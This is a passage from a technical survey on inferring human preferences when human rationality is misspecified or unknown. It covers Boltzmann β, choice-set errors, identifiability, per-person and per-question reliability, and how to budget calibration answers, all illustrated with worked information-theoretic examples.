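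The penalty formula applies here too. If the robot thinks the shopper is equally likely to prefer either packet by one unit, and assumes β = 1, it expects 0.16 bits from the purchase. But if the shopper noticed only one packet, they would have bought it whatever they preferred, so the purchase carries no information about their preference and the robot loses 0.17 bits.

Freedman and colleagues classified such errors by how the assumed set relates to the real one, and by whether the best option across both sets was really available to the person. They tested each class on four grids with lava, using a simulated person who always demonstrated the best available path. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the real choice set, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

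| Assumed choice set | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret. The worst of the 24 cases had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of the mean.

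These disasters can happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set. In one example, the person could choose between only two paths, both poor, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the options were that path and several shorter ones with less lava, leaving out the path the person had rejected, so it concluded that the person liked long paths through lava.

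The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the assumed and real sets turns one kind of error into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is exactly zero if the person would choose the same option from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely with the roles swapped. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced, since a designer may, for example, regularly overlook the same human limitation.

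They suggest erring towards a large assumed set, since it is less likely to leave out real options. But the robot in the peanut example goes wrong because its set is too large. Each added option may be better than anything the person could have done, which would move the error from the second row of the table to the fourth. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's set also included one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The extra path led to a regret of 0.67.

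### Which errors are harmless with unlimited data

Some errors in the response model stop mattering when there is enough data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies how far a person can depart from the assumed model before a learner gets the wrong answer. The learner observes the person's whole policy and finds a utility function that would produce it under that model.

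A learner that uses the Boltzmann model with the wrong β provably still ranks every policy correctly. Since behaviour identifies only the product of β and utility, a learner that assumes four times the true β infers utilities a quarter of the true size, which changes no ranking. A wrong β is the only error that always leaves the ranking of policies intact. A learner that needs only the best policy can tolerate much more error in the model, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often.

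A learner that assumes perfect rationality has no such tolerance. The standard models also have no tolerance for a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate find the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

The result for β holds only if the same β applies to all the feedback. Suppose a person cares equally about speed and clearance, with a weight of 1 on each, but answers questions about speed with β = 2 and questions about clearance with β = 0.5. A learner that assumes β = 1 will infer weights of 2 and 0.5, however many answers it collects. It will give up four units of clearance for one unit of speed, when the person would give up only one. The same error occurs if speed is learned from comparisons and clearance from demonstrations, and people are better at one than the other.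 Using a single default β for several types of feedback can therefore cause a permanent error, while the wrong β for a single type causes only a temporary one if the aim is to rank policies.

These theorems require a perfect ranking, so they do not show whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the result. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the result. When actions are continuous, it is always possible to construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, but whose data lead the learner to badly wrong parameters. The construction alters behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, so the two models hardly differ overall but fit those data very differently.

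Their second answer rules out such constructions by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the parameters. Roughly, as a parameter increases, an action that has started to become less likely cannot become more likely again. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's,

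where c measures how sharply the log-probability curves. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so better models of people come with a better guarantee.

Hong and colleagues tested this in 2022 with simulated biases and with ten people who played a game of landing a spacecraft. The players tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them and treated that policy as the true model of human behaviour. The learner's estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved as its model of them moved from near-perfect play towards this policy.

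Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred utility function. They object that the bound assumes a single best-fitting utility function, which is rarely the case, and that nobody has established when the concavity condition holds. They also object to measuring error by the squared distance between parameters, because doubling every utility can produce a large distance without changing any decision. Two functions with tiny utilities can also be close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

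The two papers are compatible, since one gives conditions that rule out the failures the other shows are possible. The experiments support the more optimistic view, but in each of them the learner had to estimate only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. That leaves few ways to make the errors that worry Skalse and Abate.

### Changing β from one comparison to the next

If people are less reliable on some questions than others, the learner could use a different β for each answer. In May 2026, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposed doing this when training language models on comparisons. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the reply a person chose reflects a cognitive bias. The learner then sets

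β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))),

where t is a threshold and k controls how abruptly β falls from near 1 to near 0 as D passes it. D depends on the reply the person chose, so the learner still gives full weight to someone who avoids the bias on a question designed to trigger it.

The experiments simulated people choosing between a correct reply and a biased one, across 29 kinds of bias. The simulated people preferred the biased reply three times out of four. A model trained on these choices with β fixed at 1 answered about 1.7% of test questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before this training. With a variable β, it answered 67.6% correctly.

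A fixed β could not have solved this problem, because it gives every choice the same weight and most of the choices are biased. With a variable β, the learned utility function favours the correct reply only if β is more than three times as high for the correct choices as for the biased ones. With five biased choices for every correct one, β has to be more than five times as high. Accuracy with a variable β fell from 82.7% when the two kinds of choice were equally common to 53.5% at five to one.

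Much of the improvement comes from the judge's own knowledge. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The judge is in effect a second source of feedback about which reply is better, so the figures do not measure how much more the learner learned from the human choices.

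A β that depends on the answer also doesn't give a proper response model. Suppose the correct reply is better by one unit, and the learner uses β = 0.9 if the person picks it and 0.1 if they pick the other. The formula then gives the two answers probabilities of 0.71 and 0.48, which add up to 1.19. The method can still work for weighting data, but a learner must correct these probabilities before using them to calculate mutual information. Lowering β also only gives a biased answer less weight. A learner with a model of the bias could instead correct for it and recover whatever the answer reveals about the person's preferences.

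## Learning the utility function when the rationality is unknown

A learner that is unsure of β does not have to commit to one value and risk being wrong. It can treat β as a nuisance parameter, with its own prior, and average the response model over it:

P(c | θ) = Σ P(β) P(c | θ, β), summing over the possible values of β.

If both priors are right, this average is the correct response model for a learner that doesn't know β, so there is no penalty for misspecification. The learner still gets less information about the utility function than it would if it knew β.

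### The price of not knowing β

The chain rule gives the exact difference. Consider how much the answer C and the value of β would together reveal about θ. The learner could find out β first and then see the answer, or see the answer first and then find out β. Both orders give the same total:

I(θ; β) + I(θ; C | β) = I(θ; C) + I(θ; β | C).

If the priors on θ and β are independent, β alone reveals nothing about θ, so the first term is zero and

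I(θ; C | β) − I(θ; C) = I(θ; β | C).

The left side is the average information an answer gives about θ when the learner knows β, minus the average when it doesn't. The right side is how much more the learner would find out about θ if someone told it β after the answer arrived. Mutual information is never negative, so knowing β never reduces the information on average.

Suppose the learner considers two utility functions equally likely, one that puts option a ahead by 1 and one that puts b ahead by 1, and the person's rationality β is 0 or 3 with equal chance. If the learner knows β, an answer gives 0.72 bits about the utility function at β = 3 and none at β = 0, an average of 0.36 bits. If the learner doesn't know β, it expects the person to pick the better option 73% of the time, halfway between 50% at β = 0 and 95% at β = 3, and an answer gives 0.15 bits. Not knowing β therefore reduces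 the information by 0.21 bits, more than half of the 0.36 bits the learner would get on average if it knew β.

The right-hand side gives the same figure. After the person picks a, the learner is 73% sure that a is better, which leaves 0.85 bits of uncertainty. Finding out that β was 3 would make it 95% sure, with 0.28 bits left, while finding out that β was 0 would return it to 50%, with 1 bit left. The average of the two is 0.64 bits, which is 0.21 lower than 0.85.

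The information lost by not knowing β can shrink as answers accumulate. If the person answers the same question repeatedly with independent errors, the loss is 0.22 bits after two answers but only 0.05 after ten. Ten answers that nearly all agree show that the person isn't guessing, so the learner can infer β from them. This inference works only because the learner already knows that the options are one unit apart.

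It also matters that the priors on θ and β are independent. If the learner believed that careful people tend to prefer a, learning β would itself give evidence about θ, and the information about θ lost by not knowing β would be I(θ; β | C) − I(θ; β), which can be negative.

### Why information about everything is the wrong score

A learner with two unknowns might be tempted to pick the question that reveals most about both together. That total also splits in two:

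I(θ, β; C) = I(θ; C) + I(β; C | θ).

The last term counts information about the person's reliability, which is useful only if it helps the learner infer the utility function. Suppose the learner from the last example can ask about two options that are half a unit apart in an unknown order, or about two that it already knows are one unit apart.

| Question | Bits about θ and β together | Bits about θ |
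|---|---|---|
| Half a unit apart, order unknown | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| One unit apart, order known | 0.21 | 0 |

The total favours a question that can reveal nothing about the utility function. Information about β may later make other answers easier to interpret, but the learner can count that benefit by scoring a whole series of questions on what the series reveals about θ.

Feng and Marzouk (2019), in *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design*, call information about the parameters of interest alone "focused", and contrast it with joint information in an example that has an exact solution. An experimenter wants to know θ and does not care about a second quantity, η. Both have standard normal priors. The experimenter chooses a setting d between 0 and 1 and gets two readings:

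y₁ = dθ + noise, y₂ = (1 − d)η + noise.

A higher d makes the reading of θ clearer and the reading of η fainter. If the noise has variance σ², the two scores are

focused: ½ log₂(1 + d²/σ²)

joint: ½ log₂(1 + d²/σ²) + ½ log₂(1 + (1 − d)²/σ²).

The focused score is highest at d = 1, where the experimenter ignores η, but the joint score is highest at d = ½ if the noise variance is below 1/8. With a variance of 0.01, d = ½ gives 4.70 bits in total but only 2.35 about θ, while d = 1 gives 3.33 bits, all about θ. An experimenter who maximised the joint score would therefore learn roughly 1 bit less about θ, the quantity they wanted to know.

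In this example each reading depends on only one of the unknowns, so not knowing η doesn't hinder the learner, and the only mistake is in the scoring. In a comparison, β affects every answer, so not knowing β can hinder the learner even when it uses the right score.

The focused score takes more computation. In the nested Monte Carlo method, the learner estimates P(c) by averaging over samples of θ, and with a nuisance parameter it also has to estimate P(c | θ) by a separate average. Bartuska, Espath and Tempone (2023), in *Laplace-Based Strategies for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design with Nuisance Uncertainty*, show that sampling errors in the two averages bias the result in opposite directions. They nevertheless choose sample sizes as if the biases added up, because an error estimate that relied on cancellation would be unreliable. A single β is easy to handle because summing over a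 few dozen values is enough. The extra computation becomes substantial when the nuisance parameters include a set of biases or a separate β for each person.

### Only the product matters

Unlimited answers eliminated the loss from not knowing β in the example with β = 0 or 3, but they usually can't, because choices identify only the product βΔ, where Δ is the utility gap. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes this ambiguity as a failure to distinguish a highly rational player in a low-stakes game from a highly irrational one in a high-stakes game.

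Fisher information shows the same thing. The log-odds of choosing a over b are βΔ, which changes by β for each unit of Δ and by Δ for each unit of β, so one answer has the Fisher matrix

F(Δ, β) = q(1 − q) × [ β², βΔ ; βΔ, Δ² ],

with the rows separated by a semicolon. Its determinant is q²(1 − q)² (β²Δ² − β²Δ²) = 0. A two-by-two matrix with a zero determinant has rank one at most, which means that the answer is informative in only one direction. If Δ rises by 1% and β falls by 1%, the probability of the answer does not change to first order. Xing proves this, and shows that the rank is still at most one if the learner is also unsure about a bias towards one of the options.

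Repeating a question multiplies the information matrix by the number of answers, so its determinant stays at zero. Asking different questions helps determine the ratios between utility gaps, but not their common scale. With d weights w and one shared β, multiplying w by a positive constant and dividing β by the same constant doesn't change the probability of any answer, so comparisons provide information in at most d directions for the d + 1 unknowns.

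If the learner relies on outside information about β, the uncertainty in that information limits how precisely it can estimate the gap Δ, because a proportional error in β produces a proportional error of the same size in the gap. With β = Δ = 1, a hundred answers gave a standard error of 0.23 on the gap when the learner knew β. If the learner knows β only to within a standard error of 0.5, the same hundred answers give a standard error of about 0.55, and unlimited answers would reduce it only to 0.5.

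As long as β is positive, the sign of the utility gap can be learned without knowing how large β is, because the option that the person picks more than half the time is the better one.

### What fixing the scale restores

A common solution is to normalise the utility function, for instance by requiring the squares of its weights to add up to one. This fixes the scale by convention, so β measures how consistently the person acts on a utility function of that size.

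Virk and colleagues study two players with opposed interests, each of whom follows the Boltzmann model. They assume that the payoffs are a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). They prove that the weights and the players' rationality, β, are then both identifiable if and only if the players' behaviour gives information about every weight and the players don't choose uniformly at random. Least squares gives the product of β and the weights, and dividing that product by its length separates them.

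If the learner assumes the wrong length, the estimated weights are all too large or too small by the same factor, but their proportions are right. In simulations, the error in the proportions stayed low for assumed lengths from a tenth to ten times the true length.

For decisions on behalf of one person, the proportions are enough, because the scale does not affect which option or lottery is best.

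The loss appears when the learner has to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Suppose two people share a flat. One picks a warm room over a cool one 88% of the time, and the other picks the cool room 73% of the time, so their values of βΔ are 2 and 1. If both have β = 1, the first person's preference is twice as strong, and a learner that adds up their utilities should heat the room. If the first person has β = 4 and the second has β = 1, the utility gaps are 0.5 and 1, and the room should stay cool. If the learner normalises each person's gap to 1, it gets a tie. The learner cannot tell from their choices which of these is right.

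A learner could also set the weight on money to 1 for everyone and measure all utility gaps in pounds. This makes people's preferences comparable only if we also assume that a pound matters equally to each of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says more generally that a utility function learned from comparisons does not measure welfare without structural assumptions, and that comparisons reveal differences in utility only for the range of options that people compared.

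### Rationality that differs between people

When many people answer questions about the same options, some are more careful than others. If they share one utility function, a learner can estimate their relative reliability from how well each person's answers agree with everyone else's.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) learns rewards from the choices of paid workers whose reliability is unknown. Its response model gives each item a reward and each worker a reliability β between −1 and 1, where 0 is random guessing and −1 is systematically choosing the worse item. The method alternates between estimating the rewards with β held fixed and estimating β with the rewards held fixed. To fix the scale, it centres the rewards on zero, rescales them to a standard size and adjusts the β values to compensate.

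Negative values of β create another ambiguity, which rescaling does not remove. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the learner cannot tell a crowd of honest workers from a crowd of saboteurs with the opposite ranking. The learner must also assume something, such as that most workers are trying to give the right answer.

The gains on real data were small. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older. The joint method put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.01% for a plain Bradley–Terry model that treats all workers alike. The people who compiled this dataset had already removed workers who failed easy questions, which probably left little room for improvement. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the joint method scored 69.59% and Bradley–Terry 68.04%.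 An older method with a different model of unreliable workers did slightly better, at 70.02%.

The advantage grew when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data, up to 44% of the workforce. The plain model's ranking became much worse, while the rankings from methods that estimated each worker's reliability worsened least. With very few answers, estimating so many extra parameters modestly reduced performance.

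Unlike questions about age or reading difficulty, questions about preferences may not have right answers. A worker with unusual tastes would disagree with the majority, just as a careless worker does. A model with one shared utility function would assign that worker a low or negative β and give their preferences little or even reversed weight.

### Rationality that differs between questions

One person can also be more reliable on some questions than others, as in Xing's model of limited attention. A learner that assumes a single β will then underestimate large differences in utility that are hard to notice.

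This can reverse the ranking of two options even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. The table shows one version of it, with each pair compared equally often. The last column comes from the Bradley–Terry model that best fits the choices.

| Comparison | Utility gap | β | People who pick the better option | Fitted model |
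|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted values are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first, although most people preferred A when they compared the two directly. This happens because people chose B over C much more consistently than they chose A over C. More answers would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong ranking.

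Giving each pair its own β avoids the reversal, but then the learner can infer very little from the choices. Any utility function that agrees with the majority on every pair fits perfectly, because the learner can set each β to whatever produces the observed percentage. The values 2, 1 and 0 fit the table, and so do 100, 1 and 0. If people can also be biased towards particular options in each pair, every utility function fits, including one that ranks C first. A larger model or more answers of the same kind cannot help, because the data are equally probable under all these explanations.

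The learner can at least detect that a single β is wrong. With a common β and no bias, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons add up to zero, because the gaps A − B, B − C and C − A cancel. In the example, the log-odds are 0.4, 2 and −0.4, which add up to 2, so no assignment of scores to the three options can reproduce them.

Xing applied this test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs remained. The share of the squared log-odds that was cyclic, and so could not be explained by any set of scores, was 4.2%. The average was 2.5% in votes simulated from a single set of scores, where the cyclic share arises only by chance (p = 0.008 for the difference).

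The votes came from many people and many prompts, and pooling people with different tastes can create cycles even if each person has a constant β. A response curve slightly different from the logistic could also leave a cyclic remainder. In addition, the platform chose which pairs to show. The evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, and lost significance entirely when Xing included sparsely compared pairs. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where good judgement may take the most attention, but the data for single topics were too sparse for a reliable test (p = 0.088).

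The votes also departed only slightly from a single set of scores. Fitting one lost an estimated 0.0013 bits per vote after allowing for chance, and the cyclic share in the example with A, B and C is about 31%. The Arena result is therefore decent evidence that no single set of scores fits the pooled votes exactly, but weak evidence that attention is the reason or that the model rankings are wrong.

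A low cyclic share would not show that the scores are accurate either. If people always favour longer replies by the same amount, each model's score includes a bonus for length. The log-odds still sum to zero around every loop, so the test does not detect this bias.

### Preferences and irrationality in general

So far, β has been a single number, or one number for each person or question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer if people could fall short of rationality in any way. They describe a person by a utility function R and a *planner* p, which turns any utility function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The learner knows the person's behaviour π in every situation and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

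Behaviour alone cannot rule out any utility function for the person, because for any R one can define a planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed policy π. To compute P(π | R), a Bayesian learner has to average over planners, which requires a prior on them.

The learner therefore can't rule out high regret by acting cautiously. Building on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the learner adopts, some utility function compatible with the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half of the greatest possible regret.

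Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Since applying the planner to the utility function produces the behaviour, no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

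- The person wants nothing, and their planner always produces π.
- The person values each action exactly because it is the one they take, and plans perfectly.
- The person hates every action they take, and plans perfectly to get what they hate.

A few lines of code turn a description of π into any of these. A realistic account needs more code because it has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced how much people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A description of their real preferences would have to specify how much of each price was due to the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but state it as a conjecture.

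Simplicity provably cannot distinguish a utility function from its opposite. If a planner p and a utility function R fit the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p, and the second description is only slightly longer. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. One could invent a language that gave the correct pair the shortest description, but only by building that answer into the language.

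The Boltzmann model gives a simple example of the sign reversal. Suppose β is 3 or −3 with equal chance, and option a is either better or worse than b by 1. A person who picks a may prefer a and choose well, or prefer b and choose badly. One answer gives 0.72 bits about θ if the learner knows β and none if it doesn't, so a learner that doesn't know β loses all 0.72 bits. More answers to the same question don't reduce this loss, because they show only whether β and the gap have the same sign. The joint score for the first answer is still 0.72 bits, even though the learner learns nothing about which option is better.

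Like everyone else, Armstrong and Mindermann believe that people don't systematically pursue what they hate, but they argue that this belief cannot come from observing behaviour. They call such beliefs *normative assumptions*, and infer that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Nearly every method in this literature makes one such assumption by restricting β to positive values. The theorem does not show how many more a learner needs.

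### Assumptions and measurements that help

The usual solution is to restrict the planner, and how much the learner can infer depends on the restriction. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a learner that watches someone who is still improving at a task. If the learner assumes only that the person's average regret eventually falls to zero, it can identify their preferred action in each situation but can learn nothing general about how they rank the others. If it assumes Boltzmann behaviour, it can also bound the largest error in its estimate of the utility function, and the bound depends on how often the person visited each state. The paper concedes that the Boltzmann model is a strange account of limited rationality, because following it exactly requires knowing the value of every action.

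A weaker restriction on rationality can leave several possible utility functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that people weigh the benefit of paying attention against its cost. It uses choices in several environments to derive inequalities that hold if and only if some utility function and attention cost could explain those choices under this assumption. The learner gets a set of possible utility functions and attention costs instead of one estimate.

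Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues met significant practical challenges in 2019 when they tried to learn the planner (the model of behaviour) and the utility function from data in separate steps. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns learning both at once from the same behaviour.

The learner can also use tasks with a known utility function. If people compare two options that the learner knows to be one unit apart, their mistakes are evidence about β alone. Adding this evidence gives the Fisher matrix full rank, so the learner can measure unknown gaps on the same scale. At β = 1, about 20 such answers bring the standard error on β down to 0.5, but the learner must collect them in addition to answers about the unknown gaps.

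Economists use known rewards in a similar way. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers cannot infer people's rewards, beliefs and patience together from behaviour without further restrictions. But a researcher who treats the reward as known, such as 1 if the serving player wins the game and 0 if they lose, can infer more about what the player believes. The survey also cites work showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every explanation that fits the data, so a learner may not need to tell all those explanations apart.

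A known task helps only if the person cares about the stated reward and their rationality is the same in the task of interest. The second condition failed for the optimists and pessimists that Ghosal and colleagues simulated, because their best-fitting β changed with the utility function.

Response times add evidence that choices alone don't provide, since people in the 2017 tilted-bar experiment decided faster when the difference was large. Xing suggests that recording response times could help distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that people failed to notice. An extra second spent looking at one bar was also associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of real difference, although people may look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it.

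The experiment did not test the case that worries Xing most, a large difference that is hard to see. In that case, people might decide quickly because they notice no difference, or slowly because they are looking for one. The questions about the bars also had correct answers, unlike most questions about preferences. To use response times, a learner needs a model of how they depend on both utility and attention. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to that model as well, since response times are part of a person's behaviour.

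## Counting the cost of estimating rationality

The earlier comparisons of feedback types measured bits per answer, for a learner that already knows β. But some answers take longer than others, and a learner that doesn't know β may have to spend time estimating it. In the small model of speed and height, at β = 2, a demonstration gives 0.98 bits and the question "faster or higher?" gives 0.83. If a demonstration takes a minute and the question takes 20 seconds, the question gives two and a half times as many bits per minute. A fair comparison gives every feedback type the same total budget of time, money or effort, and that budget must also cover whatever the learner needs to interpret the answers.

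### What calibration can add

*Calibration answers* are answers that a person gives under a known utility function, such as a table of points, so that their mistakes reveal β. Suppose a learner can collect n ordinary answers D about the unknown utility function at a cost of c each, and m calibration answers K at a cost of k each. For each type of feedback it faces the same problem:

choose n and m to maximise I(θ; D, K), subject to cn + km ≤ the budget.

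The type with the highest maximum is the most informative at that budget. A learner that knows which decisions it will face can maximise the value of information instead.

The chain rule splits the total in two:

I(θ; D, K) = I(θ; D) + I(θ; K | D).

If the priors on θ and β are independent, calibration answers by themselves carry no information about θ, because the person was acting on a different utility function. They only help the learner judge how far to trust the ordinary answers. Since K bears on θ only through β, the data-processing inequality gives

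I(θ; K | D) ≤ I(θ; β | D).

The right side is the loss from not knowing β, so even perfect calibration can't add more than that.

In the earlier example, β is 0 or 3 with equal probability, one of two options is better by one unit, and the learner has to find out which. One ordinary answer gives 0.15 bits, and learning β exactly would add 0.21 bits. A calibration answer, about two options that the learner knows to be one unit apart, adds only 0.05 bits. A second ordinary answer adds 0.07 bits, so it is the better choice if both take the same effort to get.

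More ordinary answers raise the cap only slowly. Applying the chain rule to β instead of θ shows that I(θ; β | D) is at most I(β; D | θ), the information that the ordinary answers would give about β to someone who already knew θ. If β is about 1, with a prior standard deviation of 0.5, and the options are one unit apart, this bound is about 1.3 bits for 100 answers and 2.2 bits for 400. Replacing ordinary answers with calibration answers is therefore worthwhile only if the lost answers would have added less than a bit or two in total.

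This reasoning takes the ordinary questions as fixed, but a learner that knew β might ask different ones. In the model of speed and height, suppose β is 0.5 or 5 with equal probability. Always requesting a demonstration gives an average of 1.04 bits for the first answer, even if the learner interprets it with the right β. Switching to "faster or slower?" when β is 0.5 raises the average to 1.10 bits. The difference is small, but the learner gains it again with every new task, while the gain from better interpreting a given set of answers stays under the cap.

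Calibration can also matter more for a decision than for the number of bits. If a learner is already 90% sure that option a is better, and β is again 0 or 3, one ordinary answer can't change its choice. The answer alone is therefore worth nothing, and so is knowing β alone. Together they are worth 0.026 on average, on a scale where the options differ by 1, because the learner should switch if it knows that β = 3 and the answer is b. Estimating β from calibration answers is less efficient than being told it. Four calibration answers and one ordinary answer are worth 0.009, while five ordinary answers are worth 0.027.

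### Twenty calibration answers for five ordinary ones

Ghosal and colleagues (2022) estimated β separately from θ, which makes their experiments a useful test case. For each type of feedback, they collected five answers under each of four known utility functions to estimate β, then inferred the unknown utility function from five more. Estimating β therefore took 20 of the 25 answers. The learner that assumed β = 1 also received five answers, although it would have received 25 if both methods had been given the same total.

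The comparison of how informative the feedback types are also left out the effort of calibration. It used the true β and counted each demonstration, comparison or stop as one query. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge "ignoring the query cost in terms of cognitive burden and time required". They were studying whether a good estimate of β matters, and they describe their calibration procedure as a deliberately simple way to get one. Their results show that a good estimate matters, but not that calibration is a better use of effort than collecting more ordinary answers.

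A simple case shows how much the 20 missing answers could matter. The learner must find out which of two options is better, starting from an even prior and with a budget of 25 answers whose errors are independent. The person answers correctly either 60% or 95% of the time. The example assumes that 20 answers reveal the exact rate, which favours calibration.

| What the learner does | Ordinary answers | Gain if 60% are right (bits) | Gain if 95% are right (bits) |
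|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrates with 20 answers | 5 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Averages over 60% and 95% | 25 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Assumes 55% | 25 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Assumes 73%, as β = 1 implies | 25 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Assumes 95% | 25 | −0.78 | 1.00 |

When answers are unreliable, calibration does better than badly overestimating the person's reliability but worse than every other policy. Calibration would also do worse than assuming an average reliability if each of the 25 answers concerned a separate preference instead of the same question. A learner that treated every answer as 77.5% reliable, the average of 60% and 95%, would expect 5.8 bits from the 25 answers, while one that calibrated first would expect 1.9 bits from its remaining five.

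The accuracy of a β estimate from 20 calibration answers also depends on the type of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues report average errors in β of 0.05 for demonstrations and stops and 0.06 for comparisons. An error of 0.06 is hard to achieve with comparisons unless β is small, because 20 comparisons leave a standard error of about a third of β even with the most informative utility gaps. A demonstration consists of many separate choices, so 20 demonstrations can measure β much more precisely.

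In the user study, each person gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons in a session designed to last about 45 minutes, and was paid at least $15. Four fifths of the answers served as calibration for the remaining fifth, so if the time were spread evenly, calibration would take 36 of the 45 minutes and $12 of the $15. But the time per answer differed between the two types. A demonstration lasted at most 25 steps at six steps a second, or about four seconds of control, while people could study a comparison for as long as they liked.

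### How many answers to spend on calibration

The closest formal treatment of the budget problem comes from crowdsourcing, where companies mix questions with known answers into paid work to check each worker's reliability. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler asked how many of these control questions to include when each worker can answer only ℓ questions (*Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, 2013). Workers estimate numbers such as prices, and each worker may have a constant bias, a personal noise level, or both.

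In their two-stage method, the learner estimates each worker's bias or noise from k control questions, then uses the result to combine the answers to the other ℓ − k. The mean squared error is proportional to

(1 + a/k) / (ℓ − k),

where a is 1 if only the bias is unknown, 2 if only the noise level is unknown and 3 if both are. More control questions reduce the numerator but also the denominator. Setting the derivative to zero gives

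k = √(aℓ + a²) − a,

which is roughly the square root of aℓ. For a = 2 and 3 the formula is an approximation for large numbers of answers.

An unknown noise level is the closest match to an unknown β. For that case, with ℓ = 25, the formula gives about five control questions. Using 20 instead would roughly triple the mean squared error; 20 would be the right number for a budget of about 240. These numbers need not carry over exactly to choices between options, but because the number of control questions grows with the square root of the budget, the share spent on calibration should fall as the budget grows.

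Liu and colleagues also analyse a joint method, which estimates the workers' characteristics from their answers to all the questions, including those with unknown answers. When only the bias is unknown and there are as many workers as target questions, the best number of control questions is about ℓ divided by the square root of the number of target questions. For 25 answers per worker and 100 target questions, that is two or three. The best number falls to one as the number of target questions grows. The learner needs that one only because raising every worker's bias by a constant and lowering every true value by the same constant would leave the answers to the target questions unchanged. The joint method is more efficient if the model is right but may perform poorly otherwise.

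The joint method also relies on all the workers estimating the same quantities. If only one person gives feedback, the learner has no other answers to compare theirs with, so it has to estimate their reliability from how consistent their answers are across related questions.

### Break-even times

When calibration is a fixed cost, a more informative type of feedback needs time to recover it. Suppose type A gives 0.19 bits a minute and the learner already knows β for it. Type B gives 0.25 bits a minute, but only after 40 minutes of calibration. After T minutes, A has given 0.19T bits and B has given 0.25(T − 40). These are equal when

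T = 0.25 × 40 / (0.25 − 0.19) = 167 minutes.

B is therefore the better choice only if the learner has nearly three hours of the person's time. If B really gives 0.22 bits a minute, it doesn't catch up until 293 minutes, so a modest error in the estimated rate can make calibration look worthwhile when it isn't.

If ten tasks share the calibration, each accounts for four minutes of it, and B overtakes A after about 17 minutes per task. The total is still 167 minutes, but sharing helps because there may be nothing left to learn from a single task long before 167 minutes have passed.

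The calculation assumes that information arrives at a constant rate, but in practice both rates would fall as the learner became more certain. Under that assumption, both types would have given 32 bits after 167 minutes, enough to identify one utility function among over three billion. A learner with only 1,000 candidates needs 10 bits. At the same rates, it would get them from A in about 52 minutes and from B in about 80, including calibration, so B would never be the faster choice.

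The learner could also use B without calibrating, by averaging over β. Forty minutes of B's answers provide 10 bits at the stated rate, far more than the bit or two that calibration can typically recover. If the learner lost 2 bits in total by not knowing β, B would overtake A after 33 minutes instead of 167. So 167 minutes is the break-even time only when the learner calibrates first, which is probably not the best way to use B.

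### Calibrating, averaging or assuming a low β

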